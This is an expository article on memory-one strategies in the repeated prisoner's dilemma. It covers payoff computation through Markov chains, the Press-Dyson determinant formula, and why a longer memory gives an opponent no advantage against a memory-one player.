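# Memory-one strategies in repeated games: what a player who reacts only to the last round can enforce

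## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and strategies that remember one round

A memory-one strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game against the same opponent, in which a player chooses each move based only on the outcome of the previous round. For example, someone might help a neighbour today if the neighbour helped yesterday, and otherwise stay at home. Biologists and economists use such strategies to study how cooperation can last between self-interested individuals. Most of this work concerns the prisoner's dilemma.

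### A single round

Two players, X and Y, each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the points they get, X's first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

X scores more by defecting whatever Y does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if Y cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Y defects. The same is true for Y, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American think tank, first studied the game in the early 1950s, and its name comes from a story that accompanied it. In the version Sigmund (2010) gives in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, an attorney offers each of two suspects freedom for testifying against the other, who then serves ten years. If both confess, each serves seven years, and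 if both keep quiet, each serves one.

The four payoffs have standard letters: T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call these values conventional, but any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

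Authors usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters when the game is repeated. Two players could take turns exploiting each other, so that each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next. That averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If the temptation were 7, taking turns would average 3.5 and beat steady cooperation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated large populations playing such games and found that they settled on taking turns.

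The donation game is a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. In Sigmund's example, a donor pays 5 dollars and the other player gets 15. If both donate, each gains 10 dollars, and if neither donates, neither gains anything. If only one donates, the donor loses 5 dollars and the other player gains 15. In general, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, and the condition 2R > T + S always holds because 2(b − c) is more than b − c.

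The donation game is easy to analyze because it is additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move (−c or 0) and one that depends on the other player's move (b or 0). Refusing to donate therefore raises a player's payoff by exactly c, whatever the other player does. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not additive, since defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

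### Many rounds

From here on, the same two players repeat the single round, or stage game, so a player who defects now may suffer for it in later rounds. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly six rounds. Both defect in the sixth, as they would in a single game, because no round follows it. Since both can foresee this, nothing they do in the fifth round can change the sixth, so they defect in the fifth as well, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Sigmund finds its conclusion bizarre, because the players turn down 10 dollars in every round, but also treats it as a side issue, since people in everyday dealings rarely know beforehand which round will be the last.

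So let chance end the game. After every round somebody throws a die, and the game stops on a six. The chance that another round follows, the continuation probability, is then 5/6. The symbol δ stands for it, and a game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which here makes six. A player's long-run payoff, $s_X$ for X and $s_Y$ for Y, is the expected total of points divided by this expected number of rounds. If X gets $x_t$ points in round t, and the first round counts as round 0, then

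$$s_X = (1-\delta)\,(x_0 + \delta x_1 + \delta^2 x_2 + \dots)$$

where each $x_t$ stands for its expected value if chance plays a part. The weight $\delta^t$ is just the probability that round t takes place. The same formula fits a game that certainly continues but whose players care less about later points than about early ones, and economists then call δ a discount factor.

Many results concern a game that never ends, where the long-run payoff is the limit of the average over the first n rounds as n grows. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, point out that this limit may not exist if the players can use any strategy. Two players could cooperate for one round, defect for ten, cooperate for a hundred, defect for a thousand and so on, and their running average would keep swinging between about 1.2 and 2.8. If both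 players use memory-one strategies, the limit always exists.

### Strategies

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, define a strategy as a map from every possible history of play to a probability for each move. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a strategy has to cover 16 possible histories after two rounds and more than a million after ten.

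No strategy is best against every opponent. The best reply to a player who always cooperates, or to one who always defects, is to defect in every round. But against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout is better than defecting from the start whenever δ is above 1/2. In the game that ends on a six, for example, cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, or 18 in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the five further rounds expected, or 10 in total.

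A memory-one strategy reduces the whole plan to five numbers. One is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move first:

$$\mathbf{p} = (p_{CC},\ p_{CD},\ p_{DC},\ p_{DD})$$

Each player lists their own move first, so the two players can label the same round differently. If X cooperated and Y defected, X uses her entry for CD and Y uses his entry for DC. Six strategies come up often in the literature. The player opens with C in all of them except always defect.

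| Strategy | Probabilities after CC, CD, DC, DD | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates regardless |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects regardless |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copies the opponent's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | Returns cooperation, forgives one defection in three |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeats the last move after 5 or 3 points, changes it after 1 or 0 |
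| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates until anyone defects, then defects for good |

Some of these strategies, called reactive, ignore the player's own last move. Their entries for CC and DC are equal, as are those for CD and DD, so two numbers are enough to describe each one. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) writes tit-for-tat as (1, 0). Win-stay lose-shift and grim are not reactive, because after the opponent cooperates, a player using either one cooperates if she also cooperated and defects if she defected.

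Tit-for-tat became famous through a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit strategies and played each entry against every other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won, and it won again when Axelrod repeated the contest with 64 entrants. However, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that consistently did well across them.

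The 1/3 in generous tit-for-tat looks arbitrary, but it is the most forgiveness the player can afford with these payoffs. Let q be the chance that she cooperates after a defection, and suppose that her opponent defects in every other round. Each of his defections comes right after his own cooperation, so she cooperates and he gets 5. Each time he cooperates he has just defected, so he gets 3 with probability q and otherwise 0. Over two rounds he collects 5 + 3q, against 6 from steady cooperation, and the trick pays as soon as q is above 1/3. Defecting all the time brings him 1 + 4q a round, which beats 3 only if q is above 1/2. The stricter limit decides. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the general formula:

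$$q = \min\left\{\frac{2R-S-T}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

If T + S equaled 2R, the formula would allow no forgiveness. In the donation game both fractions become 1 − c/b, so with Sigmund's cost of 5 dollars and benefit of 15 dollars, a player could forgive two out of three defections.

### One slip, three strategies

Strategies that behave alike while both players cooperate can behave very differently after a mistake. Suppose two players with the same strategy cooperate in round 1, and one of them, X, defects by accident in round 2. The table shows what follows if neither makes another mistake, with X's move listed first.

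| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players | Two grim players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | CC |
| 2 (X slips) | DC | DC | DC |
| 3 | CD | DD | DD |
| 4 | DC | CC | DD |
| 5 | CD | CC | DD |
| 6 | DC | CC | DD |

Suppose X and Y use the same strategy and X defects by mistake in round 2. With tit-for-tat, Y copies the defection while X copies Y's cooperation, and they keep alternating roles, averaging 2.5 points each. With win-stay lose-shift, Y got 0 in round 2 and switches to defection, while X got 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1 point in round 3, so both switch back to cooperation in round 4. With grim, cooperation never returns. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that grim and win-stay lose-shift differ only in their response to mutual defection (DD).

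Win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation quickly, but the same rule leaves it open to exploitation. Against an opponent who always defects, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates every second round and averages half a point per round, while the opponent averages 3. A tit-for-tat player is exploited only in the opening round. Even so, Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that win-stay lose-shift succeeded in evolutionary simulations, which they had not expected.

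With some strategies, the opening moves affect the long-run payoffs even in an endless game. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points a round if both open with C, 1 point if both open with D, and 2.5 on average if one opens with C and the other with D. One way to prevent this, used in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, is to keep every probability slightly away from 0 and 1, as if the players occasionally made mistakes. The influence of the first round then dies out, and the response probabilities alone determine the long-run payoffs.

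### How fast strategies multiply

A player who remembers the last two rounds must distinguish 16 possible histories, so a memory-two strategy needs 16 probabilities. A strategy that remembers n rounds needs $4^n$. If the player never randomises, each probability is 0 or 1, which gives $2^4$ = 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and $2^{16}$ = 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies. A memory-three strategy has 64 probabilities, which gives about 18 billion billion deterministic strategies. Payoffs also take more work to compute, since Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, note that this requires inverting a 4 × 4 matrix for two memory-one players and a 16 × 16 matrix for two memory-two players.

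This is the practical reason theorists have mostly studied strategies that remember one round. It is less clear whether people play this way. Baek and colleagues cite experiments in which subjects misremember what their partners did, and others in which simple rules based on the last round describe most people's play well. But Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues say that people often take earlier rounds into account, particularly in games where players sometimes defect by mistake.

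### Equilibrium and enforcement

People who study repeated games usually ask which strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching strategies while the other doesn't. Two grim players form one in the game that ends on a six because, as worked out above, cooperating earns 18 points on average and defecting earns 10. The Folk Theorem, a classic result on repeated games, implies that there are many equilibria. If the game is likely enough to continue, any achievable pair of payoffs that gives both players more than mutual defection can be sustained in an equilibrium.

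An equilibrium depends on both players acting in their own interest. X's grim strategy keeps Y cooperating only if Y wants points and can work out how to get them. A Y who is spiteful or careless, or who miscalculates, may defect in every round, and X then gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Her strategy gives Y a reason to cooperate, but it does not guarantee her anything close to 3 points a round.

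X, the controller, enforces a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs if her strategy makes it hold against every strategy her opponent Y could use, however long his memory and whatever his motives. In the endless game, tit-for-tat enforces $s_X = s_Y$. X copies Y's last move, so she cooperates while he defects only when he switches from cooperation to defection (or defects at the very start). She defects while he cooperates only when he switches back. He cannot switch to defection twice without switching back in between, so X's total payoff is never above Y's and never more than 5 points below it. Over a thousand rounds the gap is at most 0.005 points a round, and over endless rounds it vanishes.

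By playing tit-for-tat, X ensures only that both players score the same. Y can still hold both at 1 point by always defecting or raise both to 3 by always cooperating. Dimou and McAvoy observe that far less is known about this kind of control by one player than about equilibria. In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered that other memory-one strategies can enforce different relationships between the players' scores, including very unequal ones.

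## How payoffs are computed when both players remember one round

When X and Y both use memory-one strategies, the next round depends only on the last one. Anyone who knows the two strategies can therefore calculate the long-run payoffs exactly, without simulating thousands of rounds and averaging the points. Press and Dyson found their strategies by studying this calculation.

### Four outcomes and the chances of moving between them

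A round ends in CC, CD, DC or DD, with X's move written first. Suppose the last round ended in CD, so X cooperated and Y defected. She now cooperates with probability $p_{CD}$. Y's strategy q is written with his own move first, so for him the same round is DC, and he cooperates with probability $q_{DC}$. They choose independently, so both cooperate with probability $p_{CD}\,q_{DC}$, X cooperates and Y defects with probability $p_{CD}(1-q_{DC})$, and so on.

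Mathematicians call a process like this, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state, a Markov chain. Its transition matrix holds all 16 chances. The rows stand for the last outcome and the columns for the next one, both in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. A bar marks the chance of defecting, so $\bar p_{CC}$ is short for $1-p_{CC}$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}
p_{CC}\,q_{CC} & p_{CC}\,\bar q_{CC} & \bar p_{CC}\,q_{CC} & \bar p_{CC}\,\bar q_{CC}\\
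p_{CD}\,q_{DC} & p_{CD}\,\bar q_{DC} & \bar p_{CD}\,q_{DC} & \bar p_{CD}\,\bar q_{DC}\\
p_{DC}\,q_{CD} & p_{DC}\,\bar q_{CD} & \bar p_{DC}\,q_{CD} & \bar p_{DC}\,\bar q_{CD}\\
p_{DD}\,q_{DD} & p_{DD}\,\bar q_{DD} & \bar p_{DD}\,q_{DD} & \bar p_{DD}\,\bar q_{DD}
\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to 1, because some outcome has to follow.

The matrix assumes that the players move at the same time. If they took turns, Y would already know X's new move when he chose his own, and his factor in each product would change. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, found that the same memory-one strategies enforce cooperation in both versions as long as nobody makes errors, but that the two versions lead to different predictions once players make errors.

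### Payoffs in an endless game

Write the probabilities of the four outcomes in round t as a row $v_t$. Multiplying this row by the matrix gives the probabilities for the round after it, $v_{t+1} = v_t M$. A stationary distribution is a row $v = (v_{CC}, v_{CD}, v_{DC}, v_{DD})$ that sums to 1 and that this multiplication leaves unchanged:

$$vM = v$$

If every probability in both strategies lies strictly between 0 and 1, any outcome can follow any other. There is then exactly one stationary distribution, and the share of rounds that end in each outcome approaches it whatever happened at the start. The payoffs are the averages of the single-round payoffs with these shares as weights:

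$$s_X = R\,v_{CC} + S\,v_{CD} + T\,v_{DC} + P\,v_{DD}, \qquad s_Y = R\,v_{CC} + T\,v_{CD} + S\,v_{DC} + P\,v_{DD}$$

Computing the payoffs therefore only requires solving four linear equations. X's payoff against a given opponent is then a function of her four probabilities, so we can search for her best reply. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2020) studies this problem.

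### Payoffs in a game that may end

When δ is below 1, the opening moves always enter the calculation. Let X open with cooperation with probability $p_0$ and Y with probability $q_0$. With bars as before, the first round has the distribution

$$v_0 = \big(p_0\,q_0,\ p_0\,\bar q_0,\ \bar p_0\,q_0,\ \bar p_0\,\bar q_0\big)$$

and round t has the distribution $v_0M^t$. Weighting round t by $(1-\delta)\delta^t$, as in the definition of the long-run payoff, and adding up all rounds gives the average distribution over the game:

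$$v = (1-\delta)\,v_0\,(I + \delta M + \delta^2M^2 + \dots) = (1-\delta)\,v_0\,(I-\delta M)^{-1}$$

where I is the 4 × 4 identity matrix. The last step is the usual formula for a geometric series, applied to matrices. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, derive the payoffs this way, and the formulas for $s_X$ and $s_Y$ stay the same with the new v.

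The inverse exists for every pair of memory-one strategies. Each entry of $M^t$ is a probability and so never exceeds 1, while the weights $\delta^t$ add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the series always converges. At δ = 1 this argument fails, and I − M in fact has no inverse, because each of its rows sums to zero. Multiplying the formula out gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$v = (1-\delta)\,v_0 + \delta\,vM$$

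As δ approaches 1, the opening term goes to zero, leaving vM = v. If that equation has more than one solution, the opening still determines which one describes the game.

### Win-stay lose-shift against tit-for-tat

Let X play win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), and Y play tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0). With these numbers, every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

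After CC both players cooperate again, so they cooperate forever and each gets 3 a round. After CD, X has scored 0 and switches to defection, while Y copies her cooperation, which makes DC. X has now scored 5 and sticks with defection, and Y copies that, which makes DD. X has now scored 1 and switches back to cooperation, while Y copies her defection, which makes CD again. Over these three rounds X collects 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 points and Y collects 5 + 0 + 1 = 6, an average of 2 each per round. The cycle contains every opening except CC, so any of them gives both players this average.

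In the game that ends when a die shows six (δ = 5/6), the order of the rounds also affects the payoffs. Suppose X opens with D and Y with C, so play runs DC, DD, CD and repeats. The formula gives v = (0, 25/91, 36/91, 30/91). X averages 210/91, about 2.31, and Y averages 155/91, about 1.70. X does better because the round in which she gets 5 comes first, and the game may end before the round in which Y gets 5.

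Now suppose that each player, in every round, does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes with a small probability ε. A prescribed probability p then becomes (1 − 2ε)p + ε, so 1 turns into 1 − ε and 0 turns into ε. The matrix becomes

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}
(1-\varepsilon)^2 & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & \varepsilon^2\\
\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & \varepsilon^2 & (1-\varepsilon)^2 & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\\
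\varepsilon^2 & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & (1-\varepsilon)^2\\
\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) & (1-\varepsilon)^2 & \varepsilon^2 & \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)
\end{pmatrix}$$

Every column contains the same four numbers as every row, so the columns also sum to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. If the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, so v = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), and no other distribution is stationary. Each player earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports the same equal shares for this pair at every error rate.

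Making errors rarer doesn't bring the payoff back towards 3, because errors also end the spells in the cycle. Three rounds of mutual cooperation contain six occasions on which a single error ends it, one for each player in each round. One three-round trip around the cycle contains only two occasions on which a single error restores cooperation. Play therefore spends three times as long in the cycle as in mutual cooperation. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a spell of mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and a spell in the cycle about 151. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, both last about a hundred times longer, so the ratio is still three to one.

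The figure of 2.25 applies only to very long games, though. If both players open with C and then slip once in a hundred moves, X averages 2.92 per round and Y 2.91 in a game of six expected rounds. With a thousand expected rounds, both average 2.28.

### When the opening move matters forever

In the error-free game, the long-run payoffs depended on the opening because play could get stuck either at CC or in the cycle of the other three outcomes. In general, this can happen in an endless game only if there are at least two separate groups of outcomes that play can never leave once it enters one. Two tit-for-tat players have three such groups: CC, DD, and the pair CD and DC.

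Players who never randomise end up in a cycle, as Sun, Su and Wang (2025) note in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. There are only four outcomes, so one must recur within five rounds, and from then on play repeats. One can follow the moves by hand and average the payoffs over the cycle. Whether a different opening leads to a different cycle depends on the strategies. For example, when a win-stay lose-shift player faces an opponent who always defects, play ends up alternating between CD and DD however the game began.

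Mirani and McAvoy point out that only certain combinations of 0s and 1s in the two strategies produce more than one stationary distribution. If one player's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, the opening can matter only if the other player uses (1, 1, 0, 0). That player repeats their own last move, so their first move determines whether they cooperate forever or defect forever.

Errors remove the dependence, but they can also change the payoffs a great deal. Without errors, any two players drawn from always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift would open with C and earn 3 each forever. You and colleagues worked out how often each outcome occurs for every pairing of these three strategies and always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and errors that are very rare but do happen, their frequencies give the row player these payoffs:

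| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

The payoffs of 4 and 1.5 come from one kind of mistake. A win-stay lose-shift player who defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates gets 5 points, so she keeps defecting until the next mistake. In the long run she defects in half the rounds.

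The same calculation is quick to repeat for all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) lists how often each cooperates with a copy of itself when errors are rare. Only three cooperate almost all the time: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after both players defected. Tit-for-tat cooperates half the time, and grim almost never does.

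Rare errors can also change outcomes in whole populations. Sun and colleagues modelled people who play with their neighbours in a network and imitate successful ones. Without errors, repeating the game made it easier for cooperation to spread among players limited to deterministic reactive strategies. Any error rate above zero eliminated this advantage.

### A payoff as a ratio of two determinants

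Press and Dyson rewrote the payoffs in a form that separates the two players' contributions. Their derivation assumes that the stationary distribution is unique and uses a few standard facts about determinants. The determinant of a square matrix is a number that equals zero exactly when one of the columns is a linear combination of the others.

Start from vM = v and subtract v from both sides, which gives vM′ = 0 with M′ = M − I. Now replace the last column of M′ with four arbitrary numbers $f = (f_1, f_2, f_3, f_4)$. Expanding the determinant of the new matrix along that column gives

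$$c_1f_1 + c_2f_2 + c_3f_3 + c_4f_4$$

where each $c_i$ is, up to its sign, a 3 × 3 determinant formed from the first three columns. The numbers $c_i$ do not depend on f.

The sum is zero if f is a copy of one of the first three columns, because the matrix then has two equal columns. It is also zero if f is the original last column of M′, because each row of M′ sums to zero, so that column is minus the sum of the other three. The row $c = (c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4)$ therefore satisfies cM′ = 0, just as v does. Since the stationary distribution is unique, c must be a multiple of v. Setting every entry of f to 1 gives the sum of the $c_i$, and dividing c by this sum gives v.

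One more step makes the formula useful. Adding one column of a matrix to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so add the first column to the second and to the third. The result is

$$D(p,q,f)=\det\begin{pmatrix}
p_{CC}q_{CC}-1 & p_{CC}-1 & q_{CC}-1 & f_1\\
p_{CD}q_{DC} & p_{CD}-1 & q_{DC} & f_2\\
p_{DC}q_{CD} & p_{DC} & q_{CD}-1 & f_3\\
p_{DD}q_{DD} & p_{DD} & q_{DD} & f_4
\end{pmatrix}$$

and the payoffs are

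$$s_X=\frac{D(p,q,S_X)}{D(p,q,\mathbf 1)},\qquad s_Y=\frac{D(p,q,S_Y)}{D(p,q,\mathbf 1)}$$

with $S_X = (R, S, T, P)$, $S_Y = (R, T, S, P)$ and $\mathbf 1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$.

The second column contains only X's probabilities. Before the last step, the first column held the chances that both players cooperate, and the second held the chances that X cooperates while Y defects. Their sum is the chance that X cooperates, which Y does not influence. The −1 appears in the two rows where X has just cooperated, so each entry is the probability that she cooperates next, minus 1 if she cooperated last time. The third column likewise contains only Y's probabilities.

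The example above provides a check. With an unrealistically high error rate of 1/4, which keeps the fractions simple, win-stay lose-shift becomes (3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4) and tit-for-tat becomes (3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4). All four $c_i$ then equal −15/64. X's payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 sum to 9, so the numerator is −135/64. The denominator is −60/64, which gives X an average payoff of 2.25, as before.

Without errors, the first column is all zeros for this pair, so both determinants are zero and the formula gives 0/0. This happens whenever there is more than one stationary distribution. Press and Dyson mention the case of two tit-for-tat players, whose scores they call indeterminate.

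Computing a payoff from the ratio form takes about as much work as solving vM = v, but the ratio form is useful because it holds for any f. Any weighted sum of the two payoffs, plus a constant, can therefore be written as the same kind of ratio, and X can try to choose her own column so that the determinant in the numerator is zero.

### What each extra round of memory costs

If both players remember n rounds, the Markov chain needs a state for every possible history of n rounds, and there are $4^n$ of these. The methods above still work. Only four entries in each row of the larger matrix can be above zero, because the next history has to consist of the old one without its oldest round plus one new outcome. But the size grows fast:

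| Rounds remembered | States | Entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |

Solving for v by ordinary elimination takes work proportional to the cube of the number of states, so each extra round of memory multiplies the work by 64. The computation is still manageable for a single pair of players who remember three or even five rounds.

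The number of payoffs needed to compare all deterministic strategies with one another grows rapidly with memory length. It is 16 × 16 = 256 for memory one, about 4.3 billion for memory two, and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for memory three, which is too many for any computer to calculate. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call this a combinatorial explosion that keeps typical evolutionary simulations from exploring the full set of strategies. They avoided pairwise comparisons by fixing criteria in advance and testing each strategy separately against those criteria.

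There are other ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Glynatsi and colleagues studied players who look only at the opponent's last $n$ moves. Such a strategy needs $2^n$ probabilities, while one that also uses the player's own moves needs $4^n$. For three rounds, this leaves 256 deterministic strategies. Nowak let mutation pick memory-two strategies at random. In each generation, every player chose one random partner, so a population of 1,000 needed about 1,000 games instead of the 499,500 needed for everyone to play everyone else. This made populations of up to 100,000 players manageable, but the simulation samples only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

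## What an opponent with a longer memory gains against a memory-one player

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gains a player nothing against a memory-one opponent whose strategy stays fixed. Suppose X reacts only to the last round while Y keeps a complete record of the game. Y could count X's defections, look for patterns in her play, or time his own defections by what happened fifty rounds ago. Whatever strategy Y uses, he could switch to some memory-one strategy that would give both players the same long-run payoffs.

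### Averaging over the rounds X ignores

In every round that comes right after a CD, where X cooperated and Y defected, X cooperates with the same probability $p_{CD}$, because she ignores everything before that round. Y may cooperate in some of these rounds and defect in others, depending on earlier events. Let $\hat q$ be the share of these rounds in which he cooperates.

X's move in these rounds does not depend on the older history that Y may use, so the two players' moves are independent. Both players therefore cooperate in a share $p_{CD}\,\hat q$ of the rounds, X cooperates and Y defects in a share $p_{CD}(1-\hat q)$, and so on. A memory-one player who cooperates with probability $\hat q$ after this outcome would produce the same shares.

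Repeating this for CC, DC and DD gives four averages, which together make up a memory-one strategy for Y. (If an outcome never occurs, any number will do.) Let M be the transition matrix for X against this averaged Y. Let v hold the shares of the four outcomes in the original game, in which Y still uses his long memory. Every round except the first follows another round, so with the usual weights for a game that may end, these shares satisfy the same equation as the payoffs of two memory-one players:

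$$v = (1-\delta)\,v_0 + \delta\,vM$$

For δ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. The averaged Y therefore produces the same v against X as the original Y, and v determines both payoffs.

Press and Dyson proved the result for the endless game. In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) extended it to games that may end, using a single substitute strategy that works for all payoff values. Press and Dyson describe Y's older memories, from X's side, as "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator".

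Suppose Y repeats the pattern C, C, D in an endless game against X, a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in three. Y has to remember two rounds, because after cooperating he needs to know whether he also cooperated the round before. Nine rounds contain, on average, four CC, two DC and three CD. X earns (4 × 3 + 2 × 5)/9, about 2.44 a round, and Y earns (4 × 3 + 3 × 5)/9 = 3.

Y cooperates after one of the four CC rounds, the one that falls on the first C of his pattern, and defects after the other three, which fall on the second C. The averaged Y therefore cooperates with probability 1/4 after CC. He always cooperates after CD and DC, and DD never occurs. With his own move written first in each pair, his strategy is (1/4, 1, 1, anything), which gives the same payoffs of 2.44 and 3.

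The substitute matches the totals over the whole game but not the individual rounds, since it makes Y defect at irregular intervals instead of every third round. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, showed that if Y knows the number of the current round as well as the last outcome, he can reproduce the probabilities of all four outcomes in every round.

The endless game is more complicated because vM = v can have several solutions. Suppose Y plays against tit-for-tat and alternates between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, each one round longer than the last. Switches become so rare that he spends half the game in CC and half in DD, and earns 2 a round. Averaging his behaviour gives a player who always repeats his own last move. This player gets 3 in every round if he opens with C and 1 if he opens with D, so he matches the original average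 of 2 only in expectation, by tossing a coin for his first move.

### Sixteen candidates for a best reply

The averaging argument shows that Y needs only memory-one strategies, but there are infinitely many of those. A second argument narrows the search for his best one. Against a fixed memory-one X, only the last outcome affects what she will do from now on. Y therefore faces a decision problem with four states, and in each state he chooses between C and D. Let V(o) be the most points he can expect from the rest of the game after outcome o. Then

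$$V(o) = \max_{y\,\in\,\{C,\,D\}}\ \big[\,u_o(y) + \delta\,E_o(y)\,\big]$$

where $u_o(y)$ is his expected payoff in the next round if he plays y, and $E_o(y)$ is the expected value of V after that round.

If defecting against a memory-one player is best after CD once, it is best after every CD, because the game ahead is the same each time. Randomizing between C and D cannot do better, since its expected payoff lies between those of the two moves. One of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, with a suitable opening move, therefore does at least as well against that player as any other strategy.

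This kind of problem is a Markov decision process. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, in *Should I Remember More Than You?*, used known theorems about such processes to prove the result for a much larger class of games and strategies. They also showed that a single deterministic reply is best for all δ close enough to 1.

Take as X a win-stay lose-shift player, who cooperates only after CC and DD, in the game that ends when a die shows six. Let A be the most Y can expect when she is about to cooperate, and B the most he can expect when she is about to defect:

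$$A = \max(3 + \delta A,\ 5 + \delta B), \qquad B = \max(\delta B,\ 1 + \delta A)$$

When she is about to defect, Y should defect too, which earns him a point and brings her back to cooperation. When she is about to cooperate, he can cooperate forever and collect 18 points, or defect every time and collect A = (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²), about 19.1 points. Always defecting is therefore his best reply, and no amount of memory would get him more than 19.1. Its advantage over cooperating shrinks as the game gets longer, and in the endless game both plans average 3 points a round.

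The argument fails if Y knows when the game will end, because the game ahead then changes from round to round. In a six-round game against tit-for-tat, Y does best to cooperate five times and defect in the last round, for 20 points. He has to count rounds to do this, because the last outcome is CC before the sixth round, as it is before the third. Lin, Tang and colleagues showed that the best reply to a strategy that remembers k rounds may require more than any fixed length of memory in such games.

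X must also be able to update her memory from one round to the next. Levínský and colleagues built an example in which she cannot. X rewards Y in round 2 if he chose the first of two moves in round 1, and rewards him in round 4 if he chose the second move in round 3. Her memory sorts all histories into two classes, "reward now" and "don't". If Y uses the same two classes, he cannot tell round 1 from round 3 and will miss at least part of the rewards, whereas a Y who counts rounds gets both. This cannot happen with a memory-one X, because each new outcome replaces the old one.

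### The payoff pairs Y can choose from

Y may also care whether X's payoff is high or low, and would then want to know every pair $(s_X, s_Y)$ he can bring about. McAvoy and Nowak showed that if X's four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, these pairs fill a polygon with at most 11 corners.

Suppose Y changes only his probability of cooperating after CC. Each time CC occurs, he then either cooperates or defects, which starts a stretch of play that ends with the next CC. His probability affects how many stretches start each way, but not what happens on average within each kind. The payoff pair is therefore a weighted average of two fixed pairs, and it moves along a straight line as the probability goes from 0 to 1. The same is true of his other three probabilities, so every possible pair lies within the area spanned by the payoff pairs of the 16 deterministic replies.

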